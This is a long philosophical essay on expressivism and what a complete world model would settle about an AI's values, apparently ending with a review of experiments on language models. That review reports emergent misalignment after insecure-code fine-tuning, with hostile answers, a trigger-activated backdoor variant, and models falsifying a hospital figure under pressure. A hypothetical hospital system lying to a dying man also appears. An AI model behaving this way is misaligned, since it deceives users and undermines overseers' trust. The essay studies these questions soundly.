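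He also suggests treating the principle as a requirement of rationality rather than a truth about the word "I". Bas van Fraassen showed that someone who violates a similar principle about beliefs will accept a set of bets that together guarantee her a loss. An argument of this sort might work for some preferences, but only if the person gives the hypothetical situation some chance of happening. The motorist has no chance of turning out to be the cyclist, so nobody can take money from him by betting on it.

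Hare also left it unclear which preferences we have to count. People have strong preferences about what their neighbours eat and whom they sleep with, even when these things never affect them. If the motorist has to count all the cyclist's preferences, he has to count these too. Hare sometimes asked only for impartiality between people's *interests*, which would exclude most preferences of this kind. Either choice may be defensible, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, having to choose is embarrassing for someone who hoped to derive a precise ethical theory from the logic of "ought" and "I".

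Daskal defends a narrower principle, on which we reflect what people are inclined to prescribe when we take them to be evaluatively informed. He says this imposes real constraints on moral judgments but doesn't establish utilitarianism by itself. The principle avoids the difficulty about the sadist because it lets us use some of our values to decide whose prescriptions to reflect.

### Whether I could have been someone else

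In step 2, the motorist has to imagine that he *is* the cyclist, with the cyclist's body, memories and desires. It isn't obvious what would remain of the motorist. Hare thought that "I might be Napoleon" is true, and that the world in which I was Napoleon would differ from this one, though not in any property we could state without naming individuals. He also thought I could consider situations in which I was a stove, a mountain or a tree, but that this would be pointless because I can't care what happens to me if I become one.

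Zeno Vendler agreed with Hare that the word "I" carries no description of a person, but warned that this fact about a word doesn't show that there is a bare self that could have occupied any position in the world. Coetzee (1992), in *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism*, argues that we can't make sense of who the person in the reversed position is, and that the desires the motorist is supposed to regard as his own aren't really his. If Coetzee is right, the motorist doesn't have the kind of reason Hare wanted for being moved by those desires.

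We might avoid the metaphysics by having the motorist imagine *being* the cyclist, or what it is like to be him, without supposing that he himself could have been the cyclist. People do this all the time, and it often makes them more considerate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it could be enough to give someone mixed feelings about the outcome of Waterloo. But it isn't enough for Hare, who wanted to show that a motorist who ignores the cyclist is imprudent about something that could happen to *him*. If there is no possible situation in which the motorist is the cyclist, he is only unsympathetic.

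### Adding up preferences about different cases

Step 6 has a separate problem, which G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson noticed in the 1980s. In Hare's example, the motorist has one preference about the street he is in and another about an imaginary case. Moving the bicycle satisfies the first without frustrating the second, so he has no conflict to weigh. If the bicycle were his own, he would have two preferences about the same situation and couldn't satisfy both.

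Hare could reply that the motorist wants one prescription to cover both cases, so he should try extending his stronger preference to both. This gives the utilitarian answer with two people but can give a different one with three. Rabinowicz imagines having arranged to meet two students and wanting to cycle there, with a strength of +4. The students dislike waiting and would rather he drove, so their preferences about his cycling are −3 and −2. His preference is stronger than either of theirs, so he keeps it when he extends it to each student's position in turn. He therefore prescribes cycling, although the three preferences add up to −1 and a utilitarian would tell him to drive.

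Philosophers have proposed several repairs. Persson suggested that he pretend not to know which of the three people he is and treat the possibilities as equally likely. This gives the utilitarian answer, but Hare didn't want moral reasoning to rest on pretence. Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg suggested that he make the smallest change to his preferences that gives him the same preference about all three positions. If we measure the change as ordinary geometric distance, this takes him to the average, which here is −1/3, so he drives.

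This result depends on how we measure the change. With three preferences of +6, 0 and −3, the average is +1, which favours the act. But if we just add up how far each preference has to move, the smallest total change takes all three to 0, which favours neither side. Rabinowicz also finds it puzzling that the measure that gives the utilitarian result puts extra weight on large changes. That looks like a concern for fairness, and utilitarians don't normally care how evenly satisfaction is spread.

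Daniel Elstein's suggestion stays closer to Hare. Each preference becomes a moral prescription that other prescriptions can outweigh, and all three prescriptions apply to every position. The total in each position is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, the result utilitarians want. This gives the motorist, or the teacher, a real conflict to resolve. But it assumes that every preference counts morally in proportion to its strength. Someone who thinks that a sadist's preferences don't count morally rejects this assumption without making a logical mistake.

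### The amoralist

Someone can also avoid the argument by never making a moral judgment. Such a person, usually called an amoralist, may know exactly how much the cyclist will mind and still move the bicycle, saying only "I'm moving it". Since he doesn't claim that he *ought* to move it, he prescribes nothing for the case in which he is the cyclist. He may even have the preference about that case that step 4 gives him, but he doesn't need to reconcile it with what he is doing now.

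Hare conceded that an amoralist can live consistently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he could therefore still hold that no "is" entails an "ought", because his argument binds only people who choose to moralize. He thought it generally prudent to do what we ought to do, so an amoralist may be mistaken about his own interests. Whether he is depends on what he wants and how other people will treat him, and such a mistake wouldn't make him inconsistent.

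The amoralist gives up moral criticism. If somebody moves *his* bicycle, he can shout at her, but he can't say that she ought not to have done it. He differs from Foot's villain, who readily agrees that an act is morally good but sees no reason to do it. The amoralist doesn't ask whether an act is morally good, though he still has to decide what to do.

### Gibbard on living with other people

Gibbard's lectures start from this need to decide. If decision theorists such as Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage are right, anyone whose plans are fully coherent acts as if she were trying to maximize expected value on some scale. The scale could measure anything, even how often she clasps her hands, so coherence alone doesn't give people a common aim.

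To get further, Gibbard adds the aim, taken from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, of living with others on a basis that no one could reasonably reject. His account of moral language doesn't require anyone to have this aim, and he says he is addressing people who share it or might come to. He then proposes a test of when an objection is unreasonable. If I complain about one of our practices, you may be able to reply that I would have agreed to it, for my own benefit, before I knew how it would affect me. Gibbard thinks this "You'd have agreed" retort has moral force.

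He applies it to a rescue. Two canoes have capsized, and a father on the bank can save either his own child, who is in the far canoe, or another man's two children, who are in the near one. Many people feel that he may save his own child, or even that he must. But suppose that the two fathers had discussed this beforehand, each with an equal chance of being the one on the bank, and were sure to keep whatever agreement they made:

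| Agreement | Children lost by the father on the bank | Children lost by the other father | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save your own child first | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Save as many as you can | 1 | 0 | ½ |

Each father can expect to do better if they all agree to save as many children as they can, even if he cares only about his own. The economist John Harsanyi proved a general version of this in the 1950s, showing that someone with coherent preferences and an equal chance of being anyone will prefer the rules that produce the greatest total benefit.

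This only helps if we know what benefits a person. Gibbard illustrates this worry with Ida and Jay, who live under one of two social arrangements. Ida very much wants a big funeral and would get one only under arrangement A. Jay thinks a big funeral is worth nothing, even to someone who wants it, since that person won't be alive to enjoy it.

| | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
|---|---|---|
| Ida's life, counting the funeral | 9 | 5 |
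| Ida's life, not counting it | 5 | 5 |
| Jay's life | 1 | 3 |
| Average, counting the funeral | 5 | 4 |
| Average, not counting it | 3 | 4 |

Before knowing who she would be, Ida would choose A. Jay would choose B, because he thinks that getting the funeral wouldn't make his life any better even if he turned out to be Ida. Whichever arrangement their society has, one of them can truthfully say "I *wouldn't* have agreed", even if they both know all the same facts about funerals and each other. Gibbard treats what is good for a person as another question of what to plan for, and says he would love to answer it but can't.

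In his last lecture, Gibbard therefore argues without using the idea of a person's good. If people follow a social contract that lets them pursue different aims within moral limits, they will sometimes face prisoner's dilemmas, in which everyone pursues her own aims and achieves less than if they had all pursued a common aim. He thinks that anyone could reasonably reject such a contract as self-defeating. Parents who care deeply about saving their children should want arrangements that give those children the best chance. Gibbard concludes that an ideal contract would give us all one shared scale of goals that takes account of what each of us has reason to want.

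### Replies to Gibbard

In his review of the published lectures, *Reconciling Our Aims*, Lenman asks what is so bad about having different aims. He imagines Troilus and Diomedes both in love with Cressida. Neither may abduct her or kill his rival, but within such limits it seems fine for each to try to win her. To create a dilemma, Lenman has to introduce a demon who gives each man a choice of two buttons. A man who presses the competitive button while his rival doesn't gets a one-in-two chance of winning Cressida and leaves his rival with none. Each man does better by pressing it, whatever the other does. But if both press it, each has less than the one-in-three chance he would have had if neither had.

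Lenman doubts that the mere possibility of such a demon shows that Troilus and Diomedes should stop competing and adopt a common goal. His example is strong, though prisoner's dilemmas also arise without demons, as when people overfish a lake. The fishermen could agree on a quota and otherwise go on wanting different things. Gibbard can point out that people who avoided *every* such dilemma would be acting as if they shared a scale. But different ways of avoiding them correspond to different scales, so his theorem doesn't determine how much weight Troilus and Diomedes should give each other's hopes.

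Lenman also objects to the equal-chance test. Suppose that in one outcome you have a lot of fun and I have none, while in another we both have a fair amount but the total is slightly lower. If we each cared only about our own expected fun and had an equal chance of being either person, we would choose the unequal outcome. Lenman therefore doubts that the test models fair conditions. John Rawls also asked what people would agree to without knowing their place in society, but he didn't let them assume an equal chance of being anyone. He argued that they would look after the worst-off group. We can't decide between these tests without deciding what is fair.

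Gibbard doesn't claim that his challenge is unanswerable. He admits that his argument assumes that people agree about probabilities and that compliance is perfect and burdens no one. A father watching his own child drown may well break his promise, and if both fathers know this in advance, they may have good reason to agree to something less demanding.

### What facts and logic leave out

The driver relied on an attitude as well as a fact, but we hardly notice the attitude because almost everyone shares it. Hare needs people to make moral judgments and to take on, at full strength, the preferences they would have in other people's positions. He also needs a rule for combining those preferences, and the meaning of "ought" doesn't provide one. Gibbard needs people to want to live on terms that others couldn't reasonably reject. They must also accept his test of what is reasonable, agree on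 what benefits a person, and expect each other to comply. An amoralist can want none of this and still have perfectly coherent plans.

Someone who does want these things can't judge however she likes. For instance, if she thinks it is fair to choose rules without knowing whom they will favour, she can't reject a rule just because it turns out badly for her. But she can still ask, as Lenman does, whether that way of choosing is fair. The question "I would have agreed to this if I hadn't known who I would be, but is it right?" is also open.

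## What a complete world model would leave unsettled in an AI

Hare and Gibbard were arguing with people, who already care about something. Most care about pain, death and their children. We can't assume this of an AI. It might know everything that people know about suffering, and its designers could still wonder what it would do with that knowledge. The expressivist explanation of why moral questions stay open for us seems to apply to any system that has both beliefs and aims.

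### From knowledge to stance

A system's world model is everything it represents about how things are, including what people value and how they use moral words. Its evaluative stance is what it favours, rejects or plans for. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A world model consists of descriptive beliefs.
2. An evaluative stance consists of attitudes or plans.
3. No set of descriptive beliefs, however large, logically includes an attitude or a plan.
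4. So two systems could share a complete world model and differ in stance, although neither has a false belief or contradicts itself.
5. To judge that something is good or wrong is, at least in part, to take a stance on it.
6. So the two systems could also make different moral judgments without either making a mistake of fact or logic.

The first four steps don't mention moral words, and many opponents of expressivism would accept them. These opponents would say that the worse-behaved system may, like Foot's villain, know that it is behaving badly. Expressivists add step 5, which makes the difference between the systems a moral disagreement.

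Suppose a hospital has two systems that talk to patients at night. Both can correctly predict any moral verdict anyone would give. A dying man asks whether his son is on the way, but the son has refused to come. Both systems correctly predict how the man would react to the truth and to a lie. They also predict that most people would call the lie wrong, the night nurse would call it kind, and the man himself would have condemned it when he was well. The first system never says anything most people would condemn, so it gently tells him the truth. The second never says anything that would distress a patient, so it tells him his son is stuck in traffic.

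The two systems would give the same answer to every factual question. But predicting the verdicts doesn't determine how a system replies, so something besides the prediction has to determine whether it follows them. Telling a system to do what people think is right wouldn't be enough, since the nurse disagrees with the majority and the model contains both verdicts. Telling it to follow the verdicts people would reach in ideal conditions would only raise Gibbard's question of which conditions to trust.

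If we ask the second system whether its lie was wrong, it may well say yes. But if it means only that most people would condemn the lie, it is using "wrong" in Hare's inverted-commas sense and hasn't yet taken a stand against lying.

A complete model would also cover the systems themselves, so both know that the first tells the truth and the second lies, and each knows which one it is. The second can therefore predict its own lie. But it can't use this prediction to decide what to say, since the prediction is true only because it is going to lie.

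### Three senses of "settle"

Expressivists deny that complete knowledge would settle an AI's values by logic. If it did, the second system would be contradicting itself when it lied. But expressivists agree that logic restricts which stances a system can consistently take. In *Convergence in Plan*, Schroeder (2018) uses "high-octane" for agreement that the meanings of words demand of every rational thinker. On Gibbard's view, everyone has to agree in this way that acts alike in every natural respect are alike morally, though Schroeder doubts that this follows from meaning. A system that lied to one patient and condemned an exactly similar lie to another would break this rule. Neither hospital system breaks it, since each would treat an exact duplicate of the dying man just as it treated him.

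Knowledge might also settle a stance in a weaker way, by making any other stance irrational. Someone who wants to live and knowingly eats a deadly mushroom hasn't contradicted herself, but most of us would call her irrational. Perhaps a system that knows all about suffering and doesn't care is irrational too. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future experiences except those on future Tuesdays. He minds pain as much as anyone when Tuesday comes, but beforehand he always prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom doesn't take sides, and says only that the man could still be intelligent, since he may predict and plan faultlessly.

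Expressivists don't have to defend this man's preference. Gibbard can call it irrational, and so rule it out for anyone in the man's position, without accepting Parfit's irreducible truths about reasons. An expressivist can also sincerely say that the second hospital system ought to have told the truth, but in saying so she disagrees with the system rather than informing it of anything. Whether an indifferent system violates a requirement that holds regardless of anyone's plans depends on the old dispute between expressivists and realists, which thinking about machines doesn't resolve.

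Finally, knowledge might settle a stance by causing it. Schroeder calls agreement that is explained this way "low-octane". For most of history, people agreed that they owed more to their neighbours than to distant strangers, probably in part because helping neighbours benefited our ancestors, who lived in small groups. Evolution may also explain why nearly everyone thinks it wrong to torture people for fun. Schroeder thinks the first view is almost certainly false and the second almost certainly true, so this kind of explanation doesn't support the view it explains.

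An engineer might connect an AI's prediction that people would condemn a lie to a mechanism that stops the AI from lying. Expressivism doesn't settle whether engineers can build such a connection, or whether it would develop by itself as the AI learned. Knowledge might produce the same stance in every AI ever built, even though the stance never follows logically from the knowledge.

Schroeder also looks for explanations between these extremes, in features of a question that make some plans more natural than others. Nobody plans to use "steal" for giving presents, though people could. If some ways of living are similarly natural, separately built systems might arrive at them even if the alternatives contain no logical error. But Schroeder is trying to explain why people agree so much more about meaning than about morality, so his examples give little reason to expect the systems to agree on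 how to live.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's paper is best known for the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples include an agent that only wants to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay and another that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that wanted to be stupid and could rewrite itself might not stay intelligent for long.

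Bostrom argues that a system could become very intelligent without discovering what is good and changing its goals to match. He points out that this follows from Hume's view that beliefs alone, even beliefs about what is good, never motivate anyone. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. A system might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might become very intelligent without acquiring any beliefs that motivate. He also suggests that a powerful system could be so alien that it had nothing like our beliefs and desires.

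Expressivists would answer the objection differently. On the view Bostrom attributes to Hume, a system could believe that honesty is good and be unmoved. Expressivists say that judging honesty good already involves being for it to some extent, but that a system can be good at prediction without making this judgment. They can therefore explain why a system could learn everything about the world and still not have found out what to aim at. They can also say that a system could judge that only counting sand is worth doing without having overlooked a fact.

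Realists can also accept the orthogonality thesis if they think knowing villains are possible. Expressivism doesn't prove the thesis, because step 3 says only that beliefs don't logically include plans, and something else might prevent people from building an agent with a particular goal. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower version. It argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible, and that if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. Expressivism can't supply these claims, because nobody can establish them by studying the word "good".

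A combination can be possible without being likely. Bostrom says in a note that his thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent system a goal of our choosing. He also thinks we can sometimes predict a system's goals, for example from what its designers intended or from the human brain they copied. He claims that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build than one with human values. This may be true, but neither his thesis nor expressivism is evidence for it.

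*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the story of the paperclip maximiser highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Classical decision theory also assumes this separation, by treating what an agent knows and what it prefers as independent variables. The paper's criticism is a fair objection to using Bostrom's orthogonality thesis as a forecast, but a weak one to the thesis itself, which requires only that intelligence and values could vary independently. An expressivist can agree with the more careful *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, which grants that some possible design may keep goals and intelligence separate but doubts that this is much evidence about the systems people build.

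### A stance without feelings

The argument also assumes that an AI can have a stance. Philosophers have written very little about what expressivism implies for AI systems, and only two papers, both from 2026, seem to apply it to them directly. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that theories on which moral judgments express emotions, attitudes or desires are badly suited to AI. In Lu's view, a future system could reason about morality, intend to do what is right and revise its own principles without having any emotions or desires. (Lu thinks that theories on which moral judgments express beliefs face a similar problem, because an AI may not have beliefs in the human sense.)

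This is a better objection to Ayer than to Gibbard. Lu describes a moral intention as a plan-like state that commits an agent to act for a moral reason, and allows that a machine could have one without feeling anything. Such a state is close to what Gibbard means by a plan. A system that reliably discards options because they break a requirement it has set itself does much of what Mira does when she rules out a hyperplan. It is less clear whether the system could have the attitudes Blackburn describes. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that an AI could in principle have the capacities John Rawls called the moral powers without being sentient. It considers the objection that such an AI couldn't desire anything, and mentions accounts on which to desire something is to have certain dispositions. If one of these accounts is right, a lack of feeling needn't prevent a system from favouring things.

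Gibbard's account of *wrongness* is harder to apply, because a system without feelings has no use for plans about what to feel in its own case. It could perhaps plan what to feel if it were the night nurse, as Holmes can plan for being Watson. But the system could more easily have a view about what to do than about what is wrong.

In the workshop paper *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, Dogkas proposes that language models express a statistical average of the human attitudes in their training text and have no attitudes of their own. This is an odd kind of expressivism, because the attitudes don't belong to the speaker. Dogkas also relies on John Searle's argument that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. If that argument works, a language model has no beliefs either, so it isn't an example of something that knows the facts but lacks a stance.

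Suppose a system has beliefs and plans and applies "wrong" to exactly the acts we condemn, but isn't moved at all. Expressivists will be inclined to say that it doesn't mean what we mean by the word. Schroeder points out that this verdict is itself a plan if Gibbard is right that claims about meaning are plans for using words. A speaker who plans to use "wrong" as a purely descriptive word may have missed nothing about how people actually speak. If we say that she misunderstands the word, we are disagreeing with her about how to use it, and a complete record of human speech wouldn't settle that disagreement.

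### Plans for belief

Gibbard's theory also raises a difficulty for the argument, because he thinks that judgments about what we ought to *believe* are plans too. *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (Gibbard 2009) uses the example of natural selection. Our evidence warrants believing in it, but Hume's evidence, a century before Darwin, did not. Someone who says this is expressing a plan to believe in natural selection if she has our evidence, and not to believe in it if she has Hume's. A complete world model would describe Hume's evidence and what he believed, but would leave open whether he believed what he should have.

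A system also needs some way of getting from evidence to beliefs. If one system expects green things to stay green and another expects them to turn blue next year, they will build different world models from the same data. So a system with a world model may already have some stance, however simple, about what to believe. Gibbard says we can't interpret most animals as asking what to believe in any full sense, and a simple program might also update its beliefs without judging that it ought to. But he argues that anyone who plans over time has to place some trust in her earlier conclusions. A system that checks and corrects its own reasoning for years seems to have something like a policy about which conclusions to trust. Step 1 may therefore be true of a world model but misleading about the system that built it.

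Accepting an "ought" about belief might seem to bear on action too. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Meaning and Normativity* explains that Gibbard's "ought" of belief applies to every agent, not only to those who are interested in the truth. A system that accepts it accepts a requirement that doesn't depend on its other goals, so it can no longer dismiss moral requirements by saying that it recognises only requirements that serve its goals.

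But the system can accept one such requirement without accepting others. In Gibbard's model, we can divide each hyperplan into a part about what to believe and a part about what to do, then replace the second part and still have a consistent hyperplan. A system could therefore weigh evidence carefully while planning only to count grains of sand. In practice, accepting requirements on belief would probably lead it to accept some on action, since investigating is an action, and a system that plans to find out the truth may also plan to protect its sensors and memory. These plans would give it a reason to find out whether the son is coming, but not to tell his father.

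Philosophers also disagree about whether judgments about what we ought to believe are like moral judgments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chris Heathwood and James Lenman think they differ, because claims about what we ought to believe reduce to facts about evidence and probability. Terence Cuneo and Christos Kyriacou replied in 2017 that the comparison holds. Carter and Chrisman (2011) list Hartry Field and Blackburn among the defenders of expressivism about such claims, and Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch among its critics. If Heathwood and Lenman are right, the difficulty disappears, because a system's views about what to believe are part of its world model. Even if Cuneo and Kyriacou are right that the two kinds of judgment are alike, a system can still make judgments about what to believe without making moral ones.

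### Modelling other minds

Hare's conditional reflection principle challenges step 3 more directly, because it implies that an AI with a complete model of the dying man would have an aversion to suffering as he does.

A lot depends on what "complete" means. The hospital systems might perfectly predict everything the man will say and do from facts about his body and history, without representing how any of it feels. Hare's principle wouldn't then apply to them. But if it's possible to know how the man feels, their world model leaves that knowledge out. Anyone who uses the argument therefore has to either count this knowledge as part of a world model and accept that it may come with a preference, or leave it out and admit that the model isn't complete. If it counts and Hare is right, no system could know everything and be wholly indifferent.

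That would be an important result, but it wouldn't give the system a humane stance. A complete model includes cruel people as well as their victims, so the system would take on the preferences of both, and nothing in the model would determine how to combine them. Its aversion would also concern only the imaginary case in which it is the patient. Like Hare's amoralist, it might never make the moral judgment that would connect this case to the man in the bed. It might not even acquire the aversion if it could know everything about the man without ever thinking of him as "I".

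### A fact the system has missed

A moral realist can object that the hospital systems never had a complete world model, because their models included what everyone would say about the lie but not whether it was wrong. If it was wrong, the second system may have missed that fact. Moore would say that the missing fact is non-natural. A naturalist like Boyd would probably say that the system represented the relevant property, perhaps in psychological terms, but failed to recognise it as wrongness.

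Suppose the second system now also knows that the lie is wrong. Expressivists will ask, as Clarke-Doane asked Williamson, whether this settles what to do. Many realists think that someone can know that an act is wrong and be indifferent. On their view, the system could gain this true belief and go on lying. Other realists think that anyone who fully understands a moral fact is necessarily motivated by it. If they are right, any system that fully understood that the lie is wrong would have some motivation to tell the truth.

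Bostrom anticipated this view and replied that a system might be superb at prediction and planning but lack some other faculty it needs to fully understand moral facts. His reply protects the orthogonality thesis, which is about intelligence, but not the argument about a complete world model, because a system that can't understand some of the facts doesn't have one. To defend that argument, expressivists have to show that no fact could move everyone who understands it, as Blackburn tried to do against Parfit. Even if there were such a fact, a system's designers couldn't rely on it, because they would have no guarantee that the system had understood it. A system that predicted every human verdict on lying to the dying man might still lack the understanding that would move it to tell him the truth.

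## What trained language models show about knowledge and stance

No experiment can test the claim that descriptive beliefs never logically include an attitude. If every AI that learned about suffering came to oppose it, expressivists could say that the learning had caused the opposition, and if none did, realists could say that they had all missed a fact. Experiments bear only on the causal sense of "settle", by showing whether knowledge and stance vary together in systems built with present methods.

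Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing and acquires most of its knowledge. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Anyone with access can then fine-tune the model by training it further on a small set of examples. Researchers can use fine-tuning to change one thing about a model's behavior and see what else changes.

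### Insecure code and hostile answers

In the best-known experiment of this kind, first reported in 2025, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered only with code that had a security hole (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*). The requests never mentioned security. For example, one user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the computer change the copy. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks.

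The researchers then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave hostile or harmful answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. GPT-4o also judged the answers, scoring them for harm and filtering out incoherent ones. The model said that AIs should enslave humans and suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

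Betley and colleagues compared the model trained on insecure code with three others. They trained one on secure code, another to comply with harmful requests, and the third on the same insecure code, but with users who asked for it, perhaps for a lesson on security. None of the three became hostile in the same way. The third comparison is the most informative because it shows that learning to write insecure code isn't enough to produce the hostility. Betley and colleagues suggest that the hostility depends on the intention the assistant seems to have in the training examples.

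They got a similar result without any code. They told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" while it continued number sequences, then fine-tuned a fresh copy on the numbers, which often included 666 and 911, without the instruction. The copy gave hostile answers, especially to questions formatted like the training data. Other teams found the effect, at rates of up to 40%, after training models on bad medical advice or risky advice about finance or extreme sports. It is generally stronger in more capable models, reaching about 50% in GPT-4.1. It also appears in models without post-training, so it can't be only a side effect of safety training.

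In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varies across questions. They could partly predict a model's scores on particular questions from its internal activity before the fine-tuning.

Betley and colleagues' article doesn't establish whether training on insecure code changed only the model's stance or also its knowledge. The code contains no information about husbands or world government, which suggests that the model's knowledge stayed the same, but the article doesn't report a test of general knowledge before and after the training. It does report a marked difference on TruthfulQA, which measures how far models repeat common human falsehoods. A model that gives a false answer may have lost a true belief, or it may now say things that it could still identify as false. The medical version is harder to interpret, because a model trained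 on bad medical advice might simply have acquired false beliefs about medicine.

Better evidence comes from a version of the experiment with a trigger. Betley and colleagues trained models that are hostile only when a cue, such as a certain word, appears in the user's message. The model's weights, and so everything it has stored about the world, are the same with or without the cue. Its conduct can therefore change a great deal without any change in its stored knowledge.

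### Do models that know more want the same things?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for signs that knowledge and preferences vary together. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked each model which implied state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They asked about each pair in both orders, usually ten times.

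They summarised each model's choices by giving every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the normal distribution. Suppose that less poverty has an average utility of 2, the kayak has 1, and both have a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose less poverty about 84% of the time. If numbers like these also predict comparisons that the researchers held back, a single ranking describes the model's choices well.

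The predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. The largest models also named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time when answering open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had rankings more similar to one another.

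This similarity is the best evidence so far that knowledge might causally determine preferences. But Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' rankings converge because developers pretrain them on overlapping data. Developers also post-trained all 23 as chat assistants and may have rewarded similar answers. Separating these explanations would require comparing models that know equally much but learned from different texts.

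Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to holding knowledge fixed. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. They also penalised changes in how the model processed ordinary text, and report that this preserved its performance. The model's agreement with the assembly on new comparisons rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. At least in a small model, researchers can change the ranking a good deal while leaving the model's ability to predict text roughly unchanged.

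Critics have mostly attacked the paper's more alarming claims. From GPT-4o's choices, Mazeika and colleagues inferred that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But they didn't tell the model that the group it didn't choose would die, so it might have been choosing between two pieces of good news. When one critic reran a similar comparison with the deaths spelled out, the exchange rate between Christian and atheist lives fell from about 5.9:1 to about 1.4:1. Critics also point to the order of the options, since some models pick "A" or "B" regardless of what it stands for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, because the rankings fit better when they average over both orders. That may be right, but averaging would also help if the models were just biased towards a letter.

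A coherent ranking also needn't be the model's own. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied models' estimates of what *a person* would pay for various items and found that no single utility function could reproduce them. Even consistent estimates would have been part of how the model represents the world, not its stance.

### Preferences without magnetism

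Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the outcomes that models choose have any of the pull on action that Stevenson called magnetism. They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method on seven newer models, and the fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told the models that if a piece won a competition, the sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked high in one version of each task and low in the other.

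Other language models then judged the pairs without knowing which was which. If the rankings had motivated the writers, the versions with preferred outcomes should usually have won:

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) against "skilled" | 61.2% |
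| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve the writing. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the choices don't reveal the kind of desires that motivate animals.

This seems right for effort on writing tasks, but the models could still have some kind of stance. An honest translator, for example, can dislike the charity that will get the prize money and still translate just as well. The models did worse when success would fund something harmful. This looks more like opposition than anything in their rankings does, though developers had probably trained them to avoid such causes. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the latest frontier models, which may behave differently.

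### Judging an act wrong and doing it

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of moral judgment and conduct in the same model. It uses 248 scenarios, including one about Dana, who works in a hospital office. The average emergency wait was thirty-eight minutes, but the hospital gets a bonus if the average is below thirty, and the bonus pays for Dana's job. In one conversation, the model reads about Dana, reasons about the case and says which option is right. In another, it reads "You are Dana" and must reply at once with the letter of an option. It does this 32 times.

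OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when given Dana's role, it entered twenty-nine minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Among scenarios selected because the model was at least sometimes tempted, in 19% of cases it usually took the action it had judged wrong, compared with 10% when Reblitz-Richardson removed the pressure. The margin of error for this difference includes zero. A more sensitive measure, based on the probability the model gives each option, shows a smaller but clearer effect.

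Reblitz-Richardson's most relevant result comes from comparing two models built on the same pretrained weights, those of Llama 3.1. The version with Meta's post-training in some sense knows what it would call right, but under pressure it often does something else. Tulu 3, Ai2's version, shows no detectable gap between judgment and action. Post-training could have taught the two versions some different facts, but they got most of their knowledge from the same pretraining, so something other than that shared knowledge must explain why they act differently.

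Reasoning about the stakes before acting moved both OLMo-3 and Meta's Llama back towards their own judgments. But in other scenarios, reasoning moved OLMo-3 towards following a written rule even when doing so would harm an absent person. These results are not enough to conclude that reflection brings out a concern for people.

These are small models, and their judgments are often unstable. OLMo-3's judgments were too inconsistent to count in 74 of the 208 main scenarios. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the gap between knowing and doing widens sharply when models act as autonomous agents.

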